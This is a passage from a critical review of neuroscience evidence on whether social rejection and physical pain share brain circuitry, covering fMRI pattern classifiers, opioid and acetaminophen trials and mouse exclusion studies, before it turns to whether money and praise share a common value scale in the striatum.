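Woo and colleagues conclude that neither pattern measures a process that pain and rejection share, but the contradiction alone does not establish this. If the heat was more salient than the rejection, the pain pattern might measure salience while the rejection pattern measures something else, such as sadness. The similar ratings of distress count against this explanation, but painful heat on the forearm may still be more salient than an equally upsetting photograph.

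There could also be a shared signal that neither classifier uses. In the four-voxel region, the sum of the voxels rises by the same amount for heat and for the ex-partner, so the sum is a shared signal. Both classifiers cancel it out because each adds two voxels and subtracts the other two.

Training made this more likely in the whole-brain analysis. The pain classifier was trained on examples in which the ex-partner condition was labeled "not pain", so training would have reduced the weight on any signal common to heat and rejection, because that signal would have made the two harder to tell apart. Woo and colleagues chose this method to find any patterns specific to each state. They found such patterns, but this does not show that common ones are absent.

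### Where the patterns did transfer

To search for common patterns, the researchers trained two new classifiers in each of many small spheres, 6 mm in radius, throughout the brain. They trained one only to distinguish heat from warmth and the other only to distinguish the ex-partner from the friend, then tested each on the other comparison. If heat and rejection produce similar patterns in some part of the brain, classifiers trained there should work on both comparisons.

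The patterns transferred between heat and rejection in the striatum, the right temporoparietal junction, the posterior cingulate cortex and the neighbouring retrosplenial cortex, and two areas on the underside of the left temporal lobe. Larger spheres and two standard maps of brain regions gave comparable results. In the dACC, the anterior insula and the area around the posterior insula, classifiers could recognise heat and rejection when trained on each, but those trained on one did not work on the other.

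These results are better evidence against a shared pattern in the dACC than the whole-brain results are, because nothing in the training discouraged a common signal. However, a region's overall activity may fluctuate for unrelated reasons, such as a lapse of attention. A classifier then does better by comparing voxels than by adding them up, so it tends to be insensitive to a rise across the whole region. Average activity in the dACC did rise in both conditions, and that rise may reflect a real common process that the classifiers did not detect.

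Woo and colleagues also report that classifiers that used only part of the dACC were right 85% and 71% of the time on their own comparisons and about 50% of the time on each other's. The 50% is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the researchers had selected that part of the dACC for having patterns that did not transfer in the search.

Of the regions where the patterns transferred, the striatum is the most relevant to the idea of a shared reward system, because dopamine there helps change the values of actions. Pain and rejection might start in separate circuits and converge on a later stage that registers how bad the outcome was, whatever its cause. The pattern results are consistent with such a stage, because they are evidence against sharing only in the core pain regions, not across the whole brain.

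They are not strong evidence for one, though. The argument from separate modifiability works only where the patterns fail to transfer, so salience could still explain the common pattern in the striatum. Painful heat and an ex-partner's face both draw more attention than their controls. Woo and colleagues suggest that the common patterns may reflect memory, context, motivated action, thoughts about other people or the brain's attempts to regulate distress. The experiment also didn't measure learning, so it cannot show that a painful burn and a rejection train the same network.

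### Other explanations for the difference

Heat reaches the brain through the skin and photographs through the eyes, so the activity patterns will inevitably differ somewhat. Comparing heat with warmth, and one face with another, removes much of this difference. But participants also concentrated on a present sensation during the heat and remembered a past event during the photographs. The patterns may therefore differ because one experience was a memory, rather than because rejection differs from physical pain. Comparing a remembered rejection with a remembered burn would help to separate these explanations. Woo and colleagues suggest Cyberball as another comparison because it excludes people during the experiment, although they expect it to cause weaker feelings than a break-up.

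The photographs also caused several emotions at once. After the scan, participants described what had gone through their minds when they saw their ex-partner. Of the negative emotion words they used, 40% expressed sadness and 23% anger, while only 10% were words such as "hurt" or "painful". If social pain is distinct from these other emotions, the rejection classifier may have learned to recognise mainly sadness and anger instead.

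The patterns could still be weakly similar even though the classifiers performed near chance. An accuracy of 59% means 35 correct answers out of 59, with a margin of error from 47% to 72%. If the true accuracy were 65%, which would indicate a weak but real similarity, a test of this size would miss it about four times in ten. Both failed tests also scored slightly above 50%. But the results rule out anything close to the 92% and 80% that the classifiers achieved on their own comparisons, so heat and rejection cannot produce the same whole-brain pattern.

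Voxel patterns also don't show which neurons are active. Woo and colleagues scanned voxels about 4 mm across and blurred the images over 8 mm so that different people's brains would line up better. Even in the striatum, different cells may therefore respond to heat and to rejection. Woo and colleagues argue that different patterns are more informative than similar ones, because they imply that the neurons' combined activity differs. This seems right, but the same neurons could still produce different patterns by responding to both states at different strengths.

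### Other people's pain

Researchers have had a similar argument about *vicarious pain*, the distress of seeing someone else get hurt. According to *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary*, the consensus for many years was that vicarious pain shares brain circuitry with physical pain, because both activate the cingulate cortex and the anterior insula. Krishnan, Woo and colleagues tested that view with 28 people in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*. The participants received three levels of painful heat on the forearm and the foot. They also looked at pictures of injured hands and feet and imagined that the injuries were happening to them.

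For physical pain, the researchers used the *neurologic pain signature*, a pattern that Wager's laboratory had published three years earlier. Its weights were already fixed, so nobody could have adjusted them to suit the new data. The signature distinguished the highest level of heat from the lowest in every participant, but it identified the more painful pictures in only 32% of participants. A new pattern trained on the pictures distinguished the most painful ones from the least painful in every participant, but it distinguished the heat levels in only 64%. Neither 32% nor 64% was significantly different from guessing.

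The visual cortex might have produced the difference, since only one of the tasks involved pictures. But when Krishnan and colleagues left out the occipital lobe, which does most visual processing, accuracy fell only to 93% for the pictures and stayed at 64% for heat. Two further studies reproduced the separation between the two kinds of pain. They also found that the pain signature responded to pressure and electric shocks, which suggests that it doesn't just detect heat on the skin.

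Pattern analysis can also find similarities, so these negative results are not simply a product of the method. *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues share common and process-specific neural representations* describes activity patterns common to two kinds of vicarious pain, one caused by pictures of injuries and the other by pained faces. The middle part of the insula contributed to both, and the common patterns did not respond to pictures that were upsetting but not painful.

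There may be more than one kind of social pain. Zhang, Qing and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Patterns of Social Pain in the Brain‐Wide Representations Across Social Contexts*, showed 65 people videos of others being excluded from a group or separated from someone close to them. They trained one classifier to recognise exclusion and another to recognise separation, and tested both on a further 35 people. The exclusion classifier distinguished separation from companionship 71% of the time in the first group but only 59% in the second. The separation classifier distinguished exclusion from inclusion 73% of the time in the first group and 69% in the second.

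Those modest figures suggest that the two kinds of social distress share part of a pattern. The similarity appeared even though each classifier was trained with the other kind of distress as a negative example, so this type of training does not always remove a common signal. A classifier trained to tell exclusion from separation was 97% accurate in the second group, but the videos showed different scenes and viewers found separation more painful to watch, so the accuracy may partly reflect those differences. The viewers were also watching other people's misfortunes, so the patterns may not apply to a person's own rejection.

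### Comparing many kinds of pain and emotion

An experiment with one kind of pain and one kind of emotion can't show that pain in general differs from emotion in general, because the difference might be specific to hot skin or to photographs of ex-partners. To address this, *Generalizable Representations of Pain, Cognitive Control, and Negative Emotion* (Kragel, Kano and colleagues, 2018) combined scans of 270 people from 18 studies. Six studies were about pain, six about negative emotion and six about cognitive control, which includes holding back a response and keeping items in memory. Each group had two studies of each of three types. The types of pain were heat, pressure and pain in the internal organs, and the types of emotion were responses to unpleasant pictures, responses to unpleasant sounds and social distress, including rejection.

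The researchers measured how similar each person's activity pattern was to every other person's. They asked whether the similarity came from being in the same study, having the same specific type of experience, or having experiences in the same broad category, such as pain. If the brain has a general pattern for pain, the activity pattern of a person with a burned arm should be more similar to that of a person with abdominal pain than to that of a person looking at a distressing picture.

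Different kinds of pain had a common activity pattern in the anterior midcingulate cortex, the name many anatomists use for much of the dACC. The average correlation between the patterns of people experiencing different kinds of pain was 0.13, compared with 0.01 between people in pain and either people experiencing negative emotions or people doing cognitive tasks. Negative emotions had a common pattern in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. When the researchers mapped all three categories in small spheres across the medial frontal cortex, they found no voxel where the three overlapped, even with a lenient threshold.

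A correlation of 0.13 is small, partly because it compares different people in different scanners. The gap between 0.13 and 0.01 also overstates the difference between pain and emotion. In the midcingulate, the activity patterns of people experiencing different kinds of negative emotion had a correlation of only 0.016 with one another. With emotion patterns this inconsistent, the expected correlation between pain and emotion would be at most about 0.05, even if the underlying patterns were identical. The study is good evidence that the midcingulate has a general pattern for pain, but weaker evidence that no emotion shares it.

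Kragel and colleagues' results are evidence against a single set of neurons that handles pain, emotion and control. But as they acknowledge, separate sets might still carry out the same calculation on different inputs.

Activity patterns distinguish pain from other states better than brain regions do. *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* tested the neurologic pain signature on 18 studies of pain, negative emotion and cognitive control. The signature identified 73% of the pain scans and wrongly labelled 8% of the others as pain, so a positive result was about nine times as likely from a person in pain as from someone doing one of the other tasks. A positive result is useful evidence, but the signature would still produce many false alarms where pain is rare.

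### A common pattern for unpleasantness

Some patterns are specific to an emotion rather than to pain. *A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature for Picture-Induced Negative Affect* (Chang, Gianaros and colleagues, 2015) describes a pattern trained on the brain activity of 121 people looking at unpleasant pictures. In tests it distinguished strong from weak negative emotion with 93.5% accuracy, and it did not respond to physical pain. But if every unpleasant experience had only its own pattern, it would be unclear how the brain could compare them.

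Wager's laboratory later looked for specific and common activity patterns in the same people. Fifty-five volunteers experienced painful heat, painful pressure, harsh sounds and unpleasant pictures, each at four intensities, and rated how much they wanted to avoid each experience in future. The researchers then jointly fitted five patterns, one to predict the ratings for each type of stimulus and one to predict the ratings for all four.

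The common pattern predicted people's ratings for every type, with average correlations of 0.66 for heat, 0.49 for pictures, 0.43 for pressure and 0.31 for sounds. Neither the common pattern nor the specific patterns were enough alone to explain the ratings. For heat, the common pattern uniquely explained 31% of the variation in ratings, the heat pattern uniquely explained 23%, and either could explain a further 32%. For pictures, the common pattern uniquely explained 21%, the picture pattern uniquely explained 32%, and either could explain a further 25%.

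The specific patterns lay mostly in sensory areas, such as the visual cortex for pictures. The common pattern included the midcingulate, the anterior insula, the amygdala and the ventral striatum, including some of the regions where Woo and colleagues had found nothing in common between heat and rejection. The two results are compatible because Woo and colleagues trained classifiers on one state and tested them on the other, whereas the later analysis searched directly for what the states had in common. In the four-voxel example, that search would find the equal weights that both specialised classifiers cancel out.

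In a new group of 95 people, the common pattern responded to unpleasant pictures but not to pleasant ones, which makes salience an unlikely explanation. This is the best evidence from pattern analysis that the brain has a general signal for unpleasantness alongside more specific ones. But the finding comes from Wager's laboratory, as do most of the pattern studies on pain and emotion described here, so independent confirmation would be especially valuable.

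It is also uncertain whether the common pattern extends to rejection, which the experiment did not test. One reason for doubt is that the pattern did not track how unpleasant 32 other volunteers found recordings of people crying and of gunshots. Like being left by a partner, such sounds upset people because of what they mean.

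## Checking with drugs and animal experiments

Brain scans can show which activity accompanies rejection, but not whether that activity makes rejection hurt. Drugs and animal experiments are a stronger test because the experimenter changes something in the brain and then measures the response. The main drugs tested are opioids, such as morphine, and acetaminophen (paracetamol), and both have changed responses to separation or rejection in some experiments. The animal evidence is fairly consistent, but the human trials are small and their results vary more than some summaries suggest.

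### What a drug can show

Suppose a pill makes both a burn and a break-up easier to bear. It may quieten a single circuit that produces both kinds of distress. It may instead act on two circuits in different parts of the brain whose cells carry the same receptor, since a swallowed drug would reach both. Or it may dull all strong feelings, including anger and delight. In animals, the drug may just cause drowsiness, which makes them cry less and react more slowly to heat.

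Extra measurements can rule out some of these explanations. Researchers can check for sedation by recording how much an animal moves, and for general dulling by asking people about pleasant feelings. The most important question here is whether one circuit is involved or two. Answering it requires acting on a small part of the brain, usually by injecting a drug there. Researchers do this in mice but not in healthy volunteers, so the human trials cannot settle the question.

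### Opioids and separation calls

Jaak Panksepp proposed that attachment grew out of the pain system, and in the late 1970s he began testing the idea with opioids. *The biology of social attachments* (Panksepp, 1978) reports that low doses greatly reduced the crying of puppies left alone for short periods. *Endogenous opioids and social behavior* (Panksepp, Herman and Vilberg, 1980) describes the same effect in guinea pigs and chicks.

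In *Effects of Morphine and Naloxone on Separation Distress and Approach Attachment*, Herman and Panksepp (1978) put infant guinea pigs alone in a soundproofed box for 15 minutes and counted their calls. Morphine doses of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 mg per kilogram of body weight reduced the calls by 35%, 61% and 75%. The infants did not move less at these doses, which suggests that the drug was not simply making them sleepy. But these infants had crossed only about two floor squares on average even without morphine, so their movement could hardly have decreased. Herman and Panksepp recommended repeating the test with a more sensitive measure of movement.

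At 5 mg/kg, the calls fell to about 6% of their usual rate, but the animals also moved much less. *Emotional pain in non-human mammals*, a 2026 review, wrongly attributes this drop to low doses, which makes the evidence against sedation as the explanation look stronger than it is.

If the brain's own opioids normally keep separation distress down, blocking them should increase it. Herman and Panksepp tested this with naloxone, a drug that occupies opioid receptors without activating them. In nine adult guinea pigs, calls rose from 50 to 76 a minute, while movement did not change reliably. Infants' calls barely increased, perhaps because they were already calling about 157 times a minute.

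Morphine also made young guinea pigs spend less time beside their caged mother. Panksepp proposed that company releases opioids in the brain and separation causes something like withdrawal, so an animal injected with opioids needs its mother less. Sedation is harder to rule out here, because the animals had to cross from the opposite corner to reach the mother, and the dose that reliably kept them away, 2.5 mg/kg, had slowed the infants in the first experiment.

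Genetic experiments make the link more specific by removing the μ (mu) opioid receptor, through which morphine produces most of its pain relief. Tchalova and Eisenberger report in *The Shared Neural Substrates of Physical and Social Pain* that mouse pups without this receptor do not make distress calls when separated but still call normally when cold, so they are able to call and still respond to some kinds of discomfort. However, Loseth, Ellingsen and Leknes (2014) point out in *State-dependent μ-opioid modulation of social motivation* that these pups also find cues from their mother less rewarding. They may therefore fail to call because they never became attached to her, whether or not separation uses the pain system.

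The same receptor is involved in pleasure. Loseth and colleagues describe rats that ate less of their favourite food, chocolate chip cookies, after a drug blocked their opioid receptors, but ate as much ordinary food as before. The separation calls are good evidence that opioids regulate distress at being alone, but opioids regulate many other states too.

Morphine can increase or reduce social behaviour. It makes isolated juvenile rats play more with others, but it makes monkeys groom each other less after a short isolation. Loseth and colleagues suggest that the animal's state explains the difference. In their account, a distressed animal seeks company for relief, so it has less need of company when morphine provides that relief. A comfortable animal seeks company for pleasure, which morphine can increase.

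Cutting or stimulating part of the brain provides evidence about location that an injected drug such as morphine cannot. The periaqueductal grey, a region of the brainstem, receives pain signals from the body and can turn them up or down. According to Tchalova and Eisenberger, damage there reduces distress calls in animals and electrical stimulation increases them, which is evidence that pain and distress share a location. But some cells in the region are active when animals make these calls, so the damage may reduce only the calling and not the distress, as removing the cingulate cortex may have done in the monkeys.

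### Opioids and rejection in people

People can report how they feel, so researchers don't have to infer distress from cries. *Naltrexone alters responses to social and physical warmth* describes an experiment with naltrexone, another opioid blocker, in which participants read messages from people close to them and from strangers. Participants on naltrexone reported slightly less social connection, but the difference was not statistically significant. The reported P value of 0.080 appears to come from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.16. A 2025 review, *Opioidergic tuning of social attachment*, describes research in which naltrexone did reduce feelings of connection, in response to loving messages and in daily life.

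Other results contradict the simple idea that opioids provide the comfort of company. In *Touch Perception Altered by Chronic Pain and by Opioid Blockade*, naloxone made gentle touch about 10% more pleasant for healthy people. In *Opioid-blunted cortisol response to stress is associated with increased negative mood*, 80 women took either 10 mg of morphine or a placebo before a stressful social task. Morphine prevented the usual rise in the stress hormone cortisol, but the women who took it felt worse after the task and wanted pleasant social touch more. If morphine dulled social pain as it dulls physical pain, they should have felt better.

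Hsu, Sanford and colleagues (2013), in *Response of the μ-opioid system to social rejection and acceptance*, instead measured the brain's own opioids. They used positron emission tomography (PET), which tracks a radioactive tracer in the body. Their tracer binds to μ receptors, so less of it can bind when the brain releases opioids that occupy those receptors. The 18 healthy volunteers learned whether people they had expressed interest in were also interested in them.

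Rejection reduced tracer binding in the ventral striatum, amygdala and thalamus. *The opioid system in depression* compares this pattern to the response to physical pain. People who scored higher on a measure of resilience released more opioids in several regions, including the amygdala and the periaqueductal grey. *Endogenous opioid system dysregulation in depression* summarises a later study in which people with depression released fewer opioids in similar regions.

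These findings suggest that the brain uses its own opioid painkillers to limit the effects of rejection. They do not show where the distress comes from, because the same opioids could relieve physical and social pain even if the two arise in separate circuits. The Depression Center's *Brain may ease pain of social rejection* reports that acceptance also released opioids in some regions, so the response is not specific to pain.

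The PET result also fits poorly with the withdrawal theory, which predicts that losing company *lowers* opioid levels. Both could be true if a sudden rejection triggers a brief release and long isolation leads to a shortage, but a study of one short rejection cannot test that.

### Acetaminophen and hurt feelings

Acetaminophen is more practical to test because people can take it safely at home for weeks. It is not an opioid, and researchers do not fully understand how it relieves pain, though most agree that it acts mainly in the brain and spinal cord. In *Acetaminophen Reduces Social Pain*, DeWall, MacDonald and colleagues (2010) gave 62 students 1,000 mg of the drug or a placebo each day for three weeks. Every evening the students rated how much others had hurt their feelings that day.

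Hurt feelings fell over time in the acetaminophen group and did not change significantly in the placebo group. From day 9 onwards the acetaminophen group reported less hurt than the placebo group, and by day 21 the gap was 0.38 points on the rating scale. But a significant fall in only one group does not establish that the drug caused it. The two trends would have to differ from each other, and that difference was only marginally significant, with a P value just under 0.10. The acetaminophen group had also reported 0.14 points less hurt on day 1, a gap small enough to be chance, so the gap grew by about 0.24 points over the three weeks.

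The gradual effect is also hard to explain, because half of a dose leaves the body in about four hours, so the drug should not build up. DeWall and colleagues suggest that people who feel less hurt may find it easier to think about a rejection differently, so the benefit grows.

Their second experiment used 2,000 mg a day and ended with Cyberball in a scanner. When the other players excluded them, the ten students on acetaminophen showed less activity in the dACC and the anterior insula than the 15 on placebo. Yet the two groups reported the same amount of distress. If activity in these regions produced the hurt, less activity should have reduced it. But with groups this small, a difference had to be very large, about 1.2 standard deviations, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on distress. DeWall and colleagues did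 not include physical pain, so they could not check whether the drug changed the same brain responses to physical pain and exclusion.

A later trial gave people 1,000 mg of acetaminophen, a placebo or no pill every day for about three weeks. UCLA Health's *A prescription for the pain of rejection* reports an 18.5% reduction in social pain, but this figure applies only to highly forgiving participants who took acetaminophen. Brooks, Cordero and colleagues (2025), in *Social pain*, a systematic review of treatments, define "highly forgiving" as one standard deviation above the average. They report a sample of 42 people, 15 of whom took the drug. In a normal distribution, about one person in six scores that high, which would be two or three of the 15, so the 18.5% is mostly a statistical model's estimate for people at that level. The researchers did not assign participants to be forgiving, so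 the trial cannot show that forgiveness makes the drug work better.

### Does the drug dull feelings in general?

Acetaminophen may also affect how people respond to other people's pain. *Acetaminophen study yields new insights into neurobiological underpinnings of empathy* (Tully and Petrinovic, 2016) discusses two experiments by Mischkowski, Crocker and Way in which the drug reduced empathy for both physical and social pain. The students, 80 in the first experiment and 114 in the second, each had a single drink containing either 1,000 mg of acetaminophen or a placebo. An hour later they read about people who had, for example, cut a finger or lost a father. Those who had taken the drug felt less distress for people in either kind of pain.

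The second experiment also tested how the drug might reduce empathy. The students heard blasts of noise and then imagined someone else hearing them. The drug made the noise less unpleasant for the students themselves, which statistically accounted for their lower empathy with the other listener, but not for their lower empathy with a player whom others excluded from Cyberball. If a single mechanism controlled all pain, it should have accounted for both, so this result gives little support to a common mechanism for noise and exclusion.

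If acetaminophen dulls emotions in general, that would explain much of this without any special link between pain and rejection. Mischkowski, Crocker and Way (2019), in *A Social Analgesic?*, found that the drug also reduces empathy for other people's happiness. *Over-the-Counter Painkillers and Evolutionary Mismatch* lists further effects, including less discomfort over difficult decisions and weaker emotional arousal. Daily ratings of positive mood did not change in DeWall and colleagues' trial, which is evidence against general dulling, but mood over a whole day may be a poor test of whether a drug weakens reactions to particular events.

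### Conflicting trials and small samples

The trial from Erasmus University in Rotterdam fits the earlier results least well. In *Acetaminophen does not affect cardiac and brain responses to social rejection*, Hofman, Wieser and van der Veen (2021) gave 72 students the drug or a placebo. The students then repeatedly predicted whether others would accept or reject them and learned the outcome. Unexpected rejection slowed the heart more than any other outcome did. Acetaminophen did not change this slowing or the P3, a brain wave that scalp electrodes detect about a third of a second after an event.

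The lack of change in heart slowing is better evidence against the painkiller account than the lack of change in the P3, because the slowing was specific to unexpected rejection. The P3 was larger after any expected feedback, good or bad, so it did not measure rejection specifically.

The drug did affect the students' predictions. Those on placebo came to expect acceptance less often as the task went on, whereas those on acetaminophen stayed as optimistic as at the start. Hofman and colleagues suggest that rejection hurt the acetaminophen group less, so they learned less from it. This is the most relevant kind of evidence for a shared teaching signal, because it concerns learning, but the drug might impair learning from any feedback. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to test whether the drug also slows learning from painful heat and from something neutral, such as being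 told that an answer is wrong.

Brooks and colleagues write that "all of the studies on acetaminophen agreed" that it reduced social pain, but the three trials they include are better described as mixed. They describe the change in predictions in the Erasmus trial, but not the unchanged heart and brain responses. In the trial by DeWall and colleagues, distress after Cyberball did not fall, and in the forgiveness trial, only highly forgiving people benefited.

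The samples of 62, 72 and 42 are also too small to settle the matter. A simple comparison of two groups of 31 has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least 0.7 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, which is plausible for a mild painkiller, would require about 175 people per group. Daily ratings make a trial somewhat more sensitive because they average out good and bad days. Small trials also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. The open-access literature seems to contain no preregistered replication of the 2010 result, meaning one whose researchers committed to their analysis before collecting data.

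Expectations can also change how hurt people say they feel. In *Effects of an open-label placebo intervention on reactions to social exclusion*, Stumpp, Jauch and colleagues (2023) gave some participants a placebo and told them that it was one. According to Brooks and colleagues, excluded participants who took it felt 0.77 standard deviations less hurt than those who took nothing. That is about the same as the gap between acetaminophen and placebo on day 21 of DeWall and colleagues' trial. The placebo group in that trial controls for expectations only if participants could not tell which pill they had. In the second empathy experiment, participants guessed their pill correctly more often than chance would predict.

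Placebos may act through opioids. *Endogenous opioid receptor system mediates costly altruism in the human brain* describes experiments in which a fake painkiller reduced people's own pain and their empathy for others in pain, and an opioid blocker could cancel the effect. This is stronger evidence of shared chemistry than relief alone, because the blocker shows which receptor is involved. However, the experiments tested empathy for pain, not the experience of rejection.

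Some drugs seem to relieve one kind of pain and not the other. Brooks and colleagues cite a trial in 71 people with fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain, in which duloxetine and pregabalin reduced physical pain but not "social pain from invalidation". Relieving physical pain alone would be half of the evidence needed for separate modifiability. However, the questionnaire asked how other people treated the patient's illness, which a drug cannot change, so the result is weak evidence about whether the two kinds of pain share a circuit.

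### Social exclusion and pain in mice

In mice, researchers can record individual neurons and deliver drugs to a single brain region, which they could not do in the human trials. The preprint *Social Exclusion Amplifies Behavioral Responses to Physical Pain via Insular Neuromodulation* (Tye, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a test called the Fear of Missing Out (FOMO) task. Hungry male mice first learned that a tone meant chocolate milkshake. The researchers then put one mouse behind a glass barrier that turned clear at each tone, so that it could watch three cagemates drink the milkshake. In one control condition it watched a single cagemate drink, and in another it saw the milkshake arrive with no other mouse there.

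After 60 trials, each mouse stood on a plate heated to 54°C. Excluded mice licked their paws more than they had before the task, and the increase was larger than in mice that had seen only the milkshake. The increase was intermediate in mice that had watched one cagemate. In people, exclusion from Cyberball did not make painful heat more unpleasant on average. The mouse task is longer and includes hunger and frustration, which may explain the difference.

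The team then recorded neurons in the anterior insula during the social task and during painful stimuli such as a pinprick. The share of neurons that responded to both the social event and the painful stimulus was no higher after exclusion than in the two control conditions. Tye and colleagues conclude that there is no significant evidence that social and physical pain converge on the same neurons there. This does not rule out that some neurons respond to both.

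The pattern across the whole population of neurons did change. In mice that had seen only the milkshake, a classifier could distinguish the response to a pinprick from the responses to other touches, but after exclusion it could not. It also failed in mice that had watched a single cagemate drink, so the change may come from seeing another animal get the reward rather than from exclusion by a group. After exclusion, the neurons distinguished milkshake from an electric shock as well as before, but distinguished less clearly between the tones that predicted them.

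Chemical signals may carry the influence from one system to the other. Oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonds, was higher in the insula during trials in which excluded mice paid less attention to the others. Blocking its receptors there made excluded mice lick their paws more on the hot plate. Tye and colleagues infer that oxytocin protects against the effect of exclusion on pain. But they describe this test only in excluded mice, and earlier work suggests that oxytocin in the insula relieves pain even without exclusion. The blocker might therefore have had the same effect on mice that had not been excluded.

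### Interaction is not identity

Exclusion can change the response to heat even if different circuits handle each, just as a bad night's sleep can make a headache feel worse even though tiredness is not a kind of headache.

The table below uses invented numbers to compare two possibilities. In the first, exclusion and heat feed the same circuit, and exclusion adds 2 units to its activity. In the second, exclusion has its own circuit, which makes the heat circuit 50% more sensitive.

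| Activity in the heat circuit | No heat | Mild heat | Painful heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without exclusion | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| With exclusion, shared circuit | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| With exclusion, separate circuits that interact | 0 | 1.5 | 6 |

The two possibilities give the same result when there is painful heat without exclusion. They differ most when there is exclusion without heat, because only a shared circuit responds to exclusion by itself. The hot-plate test used one temperature, so the increase in licking fits either possibility. Real circuits can also do both, and a shared circuit already near its maximum might show no increase. A convincing test would therefore need several temperatures and recordings from the same cells during exclusion alone.

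Social relationships can also affect physical pain. According to *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss*, people in intimate relationships can tolerate more pain, and prairie voles that show more anxiety after losing a partner are more sensitive to pain. These effects matter to a doctor treating a lonely patient in pain, whether or not social and physical pain share circuits. Each of the main results used to argue for shared circuits also has another possible explanation.

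| Result | What it supports | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low doses of morphine quieten separated young animals | Opioids regulate separation distress | Separate circuits have the same receptor |
| Mouse pups without μ receptors do not call when separated | The main receptor for morphine's pain relief is needed for normal separation calls | The pups are less attached to their mother |
| The brain releases opioids during rejection | The brain's own painkillers respond to social events | Opioids limit many kinds of stress and also respond to acceptance |
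| Daily hurt feelings fall on acetaminophen | A painkiller can ease rejection | The drug dulls feelings in general, or the result is chance |
| Acetaminophen changes predictions of acceptance | The drug affects learning from rejection | It slows learning from all feedback |
| Excluded mice lick their paws more on a hot plate | Social events change responses to pain | Separate circuits interact, or frustration raises sensitivity |

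## Checking whether money, food and approval share one value scale

Someone with a free evening may have to choose between overtime pay, a good meal and a visit to friends. The *common currency* hypothesis holds that the brain compares such different rewards by converting them to one scale of value. Brain scans give it some support, since money and praise activate the same parts of the striatum, and in at least one of those parts the activity patterns are weakly similar. But most of the studies didn't measure how much each participant valued each reward, so they are better evidence of shared regions than of a shared scale.

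### The argument from choice

The main argument for a common currency is that without one, people could not choose between unlike goods. Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2010) argue in *Processing of the Incentive for Social Approval in the Ventral Striatum* that the brain must convert rewards such as money and approval to a common scale to evaluate actions in a social situation.

Suppose a student makes the following five choices.

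| Options | Choice |
|---|---|
| Lunch or £3 | Lunch |
| Lunch or £5 | £5 |
| Praise in front of the class or £5 | Praise |
| Praise in front of the class or £7 | £7 |
| Lunch or praise in front of the class | Praise |

If lunch is worth 4, praise is worth 6 and each pound is worth 1, the student always takes the option with the higher number. The first four choices put lunch between £3 and £5 and praise between £5 and £7, so we can predict that the student will choose praise over lunch in the last choice, which involves no money. If the student had chosen lunch instead, no set of numbers could have fitted all five choices.

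However, the student could make the same choices from a ranked list: £7, praise, £5, lunch, £3. The student would only have to pick the higher option, without knowing how much better it was. Choices between combinations, such as lunch and praise together or £9, would be harder to explain with a list. But even if a single value scale fitted every choice, it would only describe the student's behaviour. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (Walasek and Brown, 2023) points out that many economists accept this. Their models assume only that people choose "as if" they were maximising utility, the economist's term for overall value, just as a planet moves as if it were solving the equations of gravity without calculating anything.

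Evidence for a common currency therefore has to come from the brain. If the brain uses one, its value signal should be equally strong for two rewards that a person values equally, and the person's choice should depend on that signal. Finding only that both rewards activate the same region does not test either prediction.

### Money and praise in the scanner

The best-known comparison of money and approval is *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum*, which Izuma, Saito and Sadato published in 2008. They scanned 19 people on two days. On the first day, participants repeatedly chose one of three cards and won 0, 30 or 60 yen. The researchers had fixed the total for each block of trials in advance. Participants then filled in personality questionnaires and introduced themselves on video, believing that strangers would judge them. On the second day, they saw their own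 photograph with words that supposedly described the strangers' impressions. The researchers had chosen the words themselves, so everyone received the same mixture of strong praise, mild praise and neutral comments.

Money and praise both activated the striatum, particularly the left caudate and putamen. Participants also saw strangers' impressions of other people, which helped the researchers check that pleasant words alone did not produce the response. In *For Love or Money*, a commentary published with the study, Saxe and Haushofer (2008) wrote that activity in such regions reflects "a common signal of reward" in the economic and social domains. The results did not establish this, because two separate signals could arise in the same region. The study also did not determine how many yen a compliment was worth to participants, so it could not test whether equally valued rewards produced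 equal activity.

Later experiments found similar overlap, but with differences between the rewards. *Neural Correlates of Reward Processing* reports that the dorsal striatum, its upper part, became active while participants anticipated every type of reward in the study. Responses to money and social rewards differed mainly once participants received them. In *Your smile won't affect me*, the ventral striatum responded when participants anticipated smiling faces but not when they anticipated money. This result doesn't clearly count against a common scale, because participants also rated the faces as more rewarding than the pictures of wallets that represented money. On a common scale, the reward people liked more should produce the stronger response. The response to faces was also tiny, covering only two or three voxels on each side.

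Blanchard, Shackman and colleagues (2024), in *Blunted ventral striatal reactivity to social reward*, studied 69 people, most of whom had a history of psychosis. Participants pressed a button quickly to earn either up to a dollar or a video clip of praise from someone they had just got to know. Both rewards activated the ventral striatum, but only the response to praise was weaker in people whom clinicians had rated as having less motivation and pleasure. This relationship remained after the researchers controlled for the response to money.

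This result shows that the response to praise carries information that the response to money does not, but it is still compatible with a common currency. A person who cares little for praise should respond weakly to it even on a shared scale, just as a shopper who dislikes olives will pay little for them, even though olives and bread are both priced in pounds. A difference between the responses is evidence against a common scale only if the person values the two rewards equally.

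The neuroscientist David Smith and colleagues addressed this problem in 2010 by measuring an exchange rate. Participants viewed faces and monetary gains and losses in a scanner. In a separate task, they could spend some of their winnings on brief views of attractive faces, and the amount they spent showed how much they valued faces relative to money. Activity towards the front of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with more attractive faces and larger gains, but it did not track this exchange rate. Activity further back did predict each person's rate. This is better evidence for a common scale than overlap alone, because it connects brain activity to what people will give up. It is still a correlation, so it does not show that people used this activity to decide.

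### Testing a classifier on the other reward

A pattern classifier can test whether money and praise produce similar activity within a region. Wake and Izuma (2017), in *A common neural code for social and monetary rewards*, used this method on the 2008 data. They trained one classifier to distinguish large winnings from none and another to distinguish strong praise from neutral comments, then tested each on the other reward. The table gives their results for the left caudate. Guessing would be right half the time.

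| Trained on | Tested on money | Tested on praise |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| Praise | 55.3% | 56.6% |

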